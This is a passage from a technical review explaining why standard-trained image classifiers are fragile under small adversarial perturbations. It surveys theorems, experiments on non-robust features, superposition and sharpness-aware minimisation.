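No real class is spread evenly over the cube, because a random point in it looks like television static. Shafahi and colleagues recognise this, and their example shows that dimension alone does not determine robustness. Enlarging handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a $b \times b$ block multiplies the unavoidable L2 distance by $b$, so the limit on the change per value stays the same. In their tests, a CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool than a classifier of enlarged digits with almost as many pixel values (3,072 against 3,136). They attribute the difference to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images.

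Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly real classes are packed. They drew the smallest box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and expressed its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For the vegetable seeds, λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels on a side to 2.91 at 96. These values are rough because they had to create many altered copies of each image to have enough for the calculation. But the theorem would need λ to be tiny, because it guarantees nothing until ε is about $\sqrt{\lambda n/\pi}$. For λ = 2.91, that is a typical change of 245 gray levels out of 255.

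*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the related objection that the natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of the images a network assigns to that class. The natural images could therefore all lie far from the decision boundary, even if most of the assigned images lie near it.

The theorem is weaker still for the L-infinity budgets that researchers usually test. At 4/255, even with $U_c = 1$, the formula gives about −9, which guarantees nothing. A better proof wouldn't help much, because not all classifiers fail at this budget. For example, a classifier could choose between two labels by checking whether a particular pixel value is above or below the midpoint. It would be useless for recognising anything, but a change of four gray levels would alter its answer only for images in which that value is within four levels of the midpoint, about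 3% of the cube.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid assumptions about the data by counting every possible image of a given size. Their theorem covers any class that contains at most half of all possible images $s$ pixels on a side. For any $c > 0$, changing $cs + 2$ pixels is enough to change the label of all but a fraction $2e^{-2c^2}$ of the images in the class. For $s = 224$ and $c = 1.5$, changing 338 of the 50,176 pixels is enough for about 98% of these images. They also show that no theorem about all classifiers could lower this number by more than a constant factor, because a classifier that adds up the brightness of the image comes close to it.

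Distance in the theorem is the number of pixels changed, and each pixel may change by any amount. The corresponding L-infinity limit is the full range from black to white, so the theorem doesn't restrict robustness at four gray levels. Photographs are also such a small fraction of all possible images that they could all be among the 2% the theorem doesn't cover.

Dai and Gifford point out that their result also applies to people. They imagine a person who either labels each image shown on a monitor or gives it no label. If more than half of all possible images look like static and get no label, then most labeled images must be a few hundred pixel changes away from having none. They suggest this is possible because of line drawings, since a few strokes are enough to put a recognisable parachute on a field of noise. The theorem holds for every classifier, including human vision, which changes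 of a few gray levels don't disrupt, so it can't be the reason such changes disrupt standard-trained networks. Adversarially trained models also support this conclusion, because the best of them still classify most ImageNet photographs correctly at this perturbation budget.

### Parameters and smoothness

A different theorem links robustness to model size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which a function's output changes with distance in its input. A small constant means that small perturbations have small effects. Suppose that a model with $p$ parameters fits $N$ training images with $n$ pixel values each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must be at least

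$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{N n}{p}}$$

About $N$ parameters are enough to fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about $N \times n$. The law holds under three conditions. First, the output must change smoothly with the parameters, and the parameters can't be astronomically large. Second, the images must come from a distribution, or a mixture of distributions, in which smooth functions stay close to their average. Third, the labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit them more closely than the true pattern does.

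The proof uses a counting argument. A single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches $N$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-Nn/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinct functions. So unless $p$ is at least about $Nn/L^2$, probably none of those with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits the labels.

Bubeck and Sellke's rough estimate, which they call highly speculative, is that good robust models for ImageNet would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. They take 14 million images and assume that the effective dimension of photographs is a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 or so values in each. As a check, they apply similar reasoning to handwritten digits and predict 1 to 10 million parameters. Mądry and colleagues had found that the accuracy of adversarially trained networks on digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters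 and reached 95% at 3 million.

The law only gives a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, so the estimate doesn't imply that standard-trained classifiers will become robust once they are large enough. A network with too few parameters can't fit the data smoothly, but one with enough parameters can still be as steep as a smaller one. Standard training doesn't require smoothness, so it may not find the smooth solution even when the network is large enough to represent it.

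More training images raise the minimum, since $N$ is in the numerator. Going from ImageNet's 1.28 million images to the 300 million of JFT-300M raises it by a factor of about 15 for the same network. Yet the largest ResNet tested by Bhojanapalli and colleagues kept more accuracy under attack after pretraining on JFT-300M than after training on ImageNet alone. The minimum therefore probably didn't limit the model trained only on ImageNet, although neither network may fit its labels closely enough for the law to apply.

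Later work has relaxed the law's conditions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a weaker minimum of $\sqrt{N/p}$ for any bounded set of inputs, and another of about $N^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the effective dimension, that holds however many parameters the model has. The second matters little in practice for images, because it is only 1.01 even with a billion images and an effective dimension of only 2,000. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have extended the law from squared error to the losses that classifiers commonly use.

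Human vision is evidence that recognition can be both accurate and insensitive to small perturbations, but not of how many parameters this takes. Adversarially trained networks are more informative because researchers can hold the architecture and size fixed. The adversarially trained Swin-L in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues reaches 62.3% accuracy at 4/255 with fewer than 200 million parameters, at least 50 times fewer than the estimate for ImageNet. It still fails on more than a third of the photographs, so near-perfect robustness could require as many parameters as estimated. A standard-trained Swin-L of the same size keeps almost no accuracy at this budget, so ordinary training doesn't find a much better boundary that is available at a size engineers already use.

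## What standard training rewards and what it leaves unconstrained

Adversarially trained networks resist small perturbations far better than standard-trained ones of the same architecture and size, so the difference must come from the training objective. The standard loss depends only on how well the network labels the unperturbed training images. The network can lower this loss by using any pattern that helps predict the labels, including patterns so faint that changing pixel values by a few gray levels reverses them.

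### One reliable feature and many faint ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial task in which this effect can be calculated exactly. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal odds, and $d+1$ numbers in place of pixels:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

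The first number matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the others is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted towards the label by η. If η is 0.03, the sign of one of these noisy numbers matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of 10,000 of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06, twice η, can move the average of the faint numbers from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. Its sign is then right only 0.13% of the time. The reliable number is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't alter its sign.

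The most accurate classifier for this task adds up the evidence from all the numbers, each weighted by how informative it is:

$$\text{score} = \ln\!\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)\,x_1 + 2\eta\sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i$$

With 10,000 faint numbers, the reliable one contributes 2.9 to the score and the faint ones together contribute 18 on average. The attack changes the 18 to −18, which the reliable number's 2.9 is too small to offset. The table shows how this classifier performs as it uses more of the faint numbers.

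| Faint numbers used | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack (budget 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 95.8% | 69.1% |
| 3,000 | 98.3% | 21.6% |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | 0.6% |

If larger networks can detect more faint patterns, increasing a classifier's size moves it down this table. More training data also helps it use those patterns. Suppose a classifier learns the weight of each faint number by averaging that number's product with the label over the training examples. The faint numbers together then predict the label 81% of the time with 100 examples, 98% with 1,000, and 99.9% with 100,000. Accuracy under attack is below 1% in all three cases.

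Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier for this task with ordinary accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$ at a budget of 2η or more. With $p$ = 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The reliable number is wrong in 5% of the examples, so a classifier that makes only 1% errors must follow the faint numbers in at least four fifths of that 5%. The attack makes the examples in which the reliable number is right look exactly like the ones in which it is wrong, so the classifier misclassifies at least four fifths of the attacked examples.

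They also prove that a linear classifier trained to minimise the ordinary loss has more than 99% ordinary accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Training it to minimise the worst-case loss instead gives accuracy $p$ on both, at any perturbation budget below 1.

Their experiments on real images show a similar pattern. When the training set is small, adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. As the set grows, standard-trained models become more accurate than adversarially trained ones. A standard linear classifier of digits uses pixels that are only weakly related to the label, whereas an adversarially trained one ignores them.

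Researchers dispute whether photographs resemble this task. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. Once the attack has shifted every faint number, the example is more typical of the other label, which isn't true of a dog photograph altered by four gray levels. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that test images from different classes rarely lie close together, and concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

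Both objections count against the idea that accurate classifiers have to be fragile, but they don't settle whether standard training produces fragile ones anyway. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that networks might rely on brittle features even when a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real image sets contain such faint patterns. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For a task with two labels, +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

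$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays correlated after the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. In the artificial task, the reliable number has a correlation of 0.90 with the label, and the attack can reduce this only to 0.84. Each faint number has a correlation of 0.03, and the attack changes this to −0.03.

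Their main experiment separates the two kinds of feature by giving images deliberately wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a wrong target label for each training image. In one version, the target is random. In the other, it follows a fixed rule, so that every image of one class gets the same new label.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the classifier gives it the target label. The L2 budget was 0.5, or about 2.3 gray levels per value if spread evenly.
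4. Label the perturbed image with the target. To a person, a picture of a dog now carries the label "frog".
5. Train a new classifier on these images from scratch, in the ordinary way.
6. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They also did this with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images.

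| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. In the version with fixed targets, a classifier that learned what people see would call every dog a frog and score close to zero. The trained classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something that the perturbations added and that also appears in ordinary photographs of frogs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that standard classifiers fail under attack because they rely on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see.

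Replications support the basic result, though the size of the effect varies. For the fixed targets on CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.4%, and *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) reports 33.2% with L2-bounded perturbations and 23.7% with perturbations of up to eight gray levels.

### Objections and replies

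With random targets, some of the accuracy may come from features that people can see. A perturbation towards "frog" can make an image slightly but visibly more frog-like, and the new classifier can learn from this because the original labels don't predict the new ones. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured the effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target images, but only 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the fixed-target images. The 63.3% accuracy with random targets therefore overstates how much invisible features contribute, while the 43.7% with fixed targets doesn't seem to. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains that the fixed-target version was designed partly to rule out such leakage.

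The new classifier might also be copying the old one. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on completely mislabelled images without perturbing them, and it still did well on the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues answered that this result supports their case. If a classifier's mistakes come from associating green backgrounds with frogs, a second classifier can learn that association from the mistakes, but the association will help on real photographs only if frogs tend to appear on green backgrounds.

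Nakkiran showed that some harmful perturbations work without changing useful features. He trained ten extra networks, then searched for perturbations that fooled a target network without changing the others' answers. At eight gray levels, these fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations, accuracy on unaltered images was 2.5%, so the perturbations contained nothing useful to learn.

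He also constructed a task with no faint patterns. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes almost large enough to turn black into mid-gray. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after one pass through the training data. Once it had memorised the wrong labels, perturbations about a ninetieth of the size the linear rule withstands changed its answer on almost every test image.

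Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results and said they had never claimed that useful features were the only cause. They had argued that removing such flaws won't make networks robust as long as the networks also rely on features that a small change can reverse.

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each CIFAR-10 training image to contain only what an adversarially trained network responds to, and standard training on the rebuilt images produced a classifier with some robustness. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and measured 42.2% accuracy under worst-case perturbations of three gray levels, compared with 3.7% after training on the original images. At eight gray levels, the classifier trained on rebuilt images had 2.0% accuracy, while the adversarially trained network used to rebuild them had 61.6%.

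*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang et al., 2023) reports only 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to four gray levels. Changing the data can therefore affect robustness to small perturbations, but it doesn't replace changing the loss.

Li and colleagues' main conclusion is that the invisible, non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. They rebuilt the training images to contain only what a standard-trained network responds to, then trained networks on them with labels and with three methods that don't use labels. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, networks trained with labels kept 65% of the accuracy that the same method reached on ordinary images. Networks trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image, kept 7%. This does little to weaken the explanation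 for supervised classifiers, since standard training will use a shortcut that lowers the loss.

### Small parts of visible objects

Invisible patterns may still be related to what people see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of larger patterns that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A slight change could then switch off the nose detector while the dog still looks like a dog.

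To test this, they trained classifiers on perturbed, relabelled images like those above, then tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the invisible patterns were unrelated to the visible ones, these classifiers would do no better than guessing. With fixed targets, where visible features point to the wrong label, a classifier of nine broad ImageNet classes was 21.8% to 25.4% accurate, about twice the 11.1% expected by chance. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was at most 14.3% on images rebuilt with an adversarially trained network, compared with 10% by chance. The two kinds of feature therefore overlap, though the effect is small on CIFAR-10.

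Larger models and more training data could improve recognition without improving robustness. A network that learns to detect a thousand small features of dogs will recognise more dogs, including partly hidden ones. But if a faint change to the image can switch off each detector, an attacker can switch off many of them at once.

### Solutions that gradient descent reaches

A training set usually allows many classifiers with almost no loss, and some of these are more robust than others. Which one a network ends up with depends on the training algorithm, a tendency that theorists call implicit bias. For certain networks and losses, including two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic loss, gradient descent in very small steps that drives the loss to zero tends towards a solution of

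$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training image } i$$

Training tends towards small parameters that still classify every training image with a margin of at least 1. The solution satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising parameter size under this constraint, but it need not be the global minimum. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that, for some kinds of data, every network satisfying these conditions is non-robust, whatever its width, even though robust two-layer networks exist.

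Small parameters can conflict with robustness. For example, suppose the training images form 100 tight clusters, 50 for each label, whose centres all have length $R$ and lie at right angles to one another. One network uses two neurons, each of which adds up the 50 patterns of one label. Another network has a neuron for each cluster, which responds only when the image matches that cluster at least halfway. Both networks classify every centre with a margin of exactly 1.

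| Network | Smallest possible $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ | L2 change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons | 14/R | R/10 |
| One neuron per cluster | at least 200/R | R/2 |

The two-neuron network has much smaller parameters, but an attacker can move an input slightly towards all 50 patterns of the wrong label at once. In the other network, the same move doesn't activate any of the neurons for the wrong label.

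*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) credits Frei and colleagues, and Melamed and colleagues, with finding further settings in which gradient descent leads to networks that are less robust than they could be. It also describes a proof by Min and Vidal that, for clustered data, gradient descent leads to a robust network if a polynomial version of the ReLU activation replaces the usual one. The outcome therefore depends on the architecture as well as the loss. All these theorems are about shallow networks and simplified data, so they show that gradient descent can favor fragile solutions, but not how strongly it does so in a Vision Transformer trained on photographs.

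### More features than dimensions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. Researchers who study networks' internal workings often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's signals. A layer with $n$ signals has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap. This is superposition, and it works well as long as few features are active at a time. The strength that the network reads off for feature $j$ is then

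$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

where $h$ is the list of signals, $a_i$ the true strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose feature $j$ overlaps with 1,000 others by 0.05 each. If a photograph activates ten of them at full strength and the signs of the overlaps are mixed, the interference is typically about 0.16. An attacker who activates all 1,000 by just 0.02 each, with the signs chosen to match, adds 1.0, as much as if feature $j$ were fully present.

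Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition, the packing of many features into fewer signals, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 signals and varied how often each feature appeared. Networks that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the packing. Because superposition can't be set directly in real networks, they compared ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's signals from a few active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, and Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition.

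Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more limited claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it. In an artificial task, they calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between features, and PGD found perturbations in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). Perturbations transferred better between networks with similar feature arrangements, with success rates rising from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted structure in small Vision Transformers, most of which had a narrow layer inserted to force features to overlap.

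The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the attack formula doesn't by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Simpler classifiers are also evidence against superposition as the main cause. The linear digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled with a single gradient step has no hidden layer to pack features into, and a classifier for Nakkiran's black and white squares has only one feature to represent.

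Superposition also doesn't clearly predict how network size affects robustness. Larger networks have more room in each layer but probably also learn more features, so the overlap between features could grow or shrink. The final layer offers only a partial test, because earlier layers may be more crowded. ResNet-18 computes its scores for ImageNet's 1,000 labels from 512 signals there, so the labels' directions must overlap. ResNet-50 has 2,048 signals, enough to give every label its own direction, but still has almost no robust accuracy at four gray levels.

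### Why hard photographs become easier

Standard training rewards a classifier for learning to recognize uncommon kinds of photograph. Suppose one training photograph in 100 shows an animal against an unusual background, and the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.01. Its loss on such a photograph is 4.6, which adds 0.046 to the average. If the network learns to give the right label a probability of 0.9, this contribution falls to 0.001. That reduction is large enough to matter for any classifier whose average loss is a few tenths, and larger networks with more varied training images can achieve it for more kinds of photograph. Unusual backgrounds and small objects cause many of the mistakes on ImageNet-A, so a lower average loss on varied photographs should raise accuracy there.

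A photograph that the classifier labels correctly with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, whether or not the classifier would get it wrong after a change of at most one gray level per pixel. The training set almost certainly doesn't contain that altered version, and random cropping, flipping and colour changes have practically no chance of producing it. Collecting a billion more photographs adds their losses to the training objective, but not the losses of their worst-case neighbours. Adversarial training includes the worst neighbour it can find in the loss.

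Some of the improvement on hard photographs may even depend on fragile features. Adversarial training cut the largest ConvNeXt's ImageNet-A accuracy by about two thirds. If the standard-trained network had relied only on features that survive small changes, its accuracy should have fallen much less. However, adversarial training is harder to do, so a network may lose accuracy for other reasons.

### Gains at one gray level

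The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues implies that a classifier should become less robust as it uses more faint features. This fits the base-size Vision Transformers, whose accuracy under perturbations of one gray level fell as their pretraining sets grew, but not the ResNets, which became somewhat more robust as they got larger.

A smaller budget changes the prediction, however. An attack with budget ε reduces the average of the faint numbers from η to η − ε, so the faint numbers together are right with probability

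$$\Phi\big((\eta - \varepsilon)\sqrt{d}\,\big)$$

This falls as $d$ grows if ε is larger than η, and rises if ε is smaller. With η = 0.03 and ε = 0.02, going from 10,000 to 40,000 faint numbers raises accuracy under attack from 84% to 98%. With ε = 0.06, accuracy is about 0.1% with 10,000 and practically zero with 40,000. The account is therefore consistent with small gains at one gray level and none at four, if many of the features that networks use are just strong enough to survive a change of one gray level. This is only a possibility, since none of these studies measured the strength of individual features in large networks.

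Another explanation is that perturbations exploit flaws specific to a single network. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 from different random starts and measured how much each successful perturbation changed the copies' combined output. On their scale, 1 means that the output changed as much as it differs between two ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a quirk of the attacked network. In the table, perturbations below 0.10 count as specific to that network.

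They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters themselves change slightly:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|v\| \le r} L(\theta + v, x, y)\Big]$$

SAM takes the maximum over changes $v$ to the parameters, up to a size $r$, and leaves the images unchanged, so it still counts as standard training. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) found that SAM improves robustness without lowering ordinary accuracy. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports the same result.

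| Budget | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, SAM | Network-specific share, ordinary training | Network-specific share, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The attack was 100-step PGD aimed at chosen wrong labels, so AutoAttack would probably give lower accuracies. At a perturbation size of one gray level, most perturbations that fooled the ordinary network were specific to it, and SAM removed many of these. At eight gray levels, nearly all of them also affected the copies, and SAM made no difference. The smallest change that altered the features shared by the copies averaged 3.3 gray levels with either ordinary training or SAM, and 13 for an adversarially trained network.

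Larger models could gain a little robustness at one gray level in the same way, by having fewer model-specific flaws while using equally fragile features. One-gray-level perturbations transfer weakly between ResNets and Vision Transformers, which fits this explanation, because perturbations that reversed features common to both should have fooled both. But Crawford and colleagues tested only ResNets on small images and didn't compare networks of different sizes.
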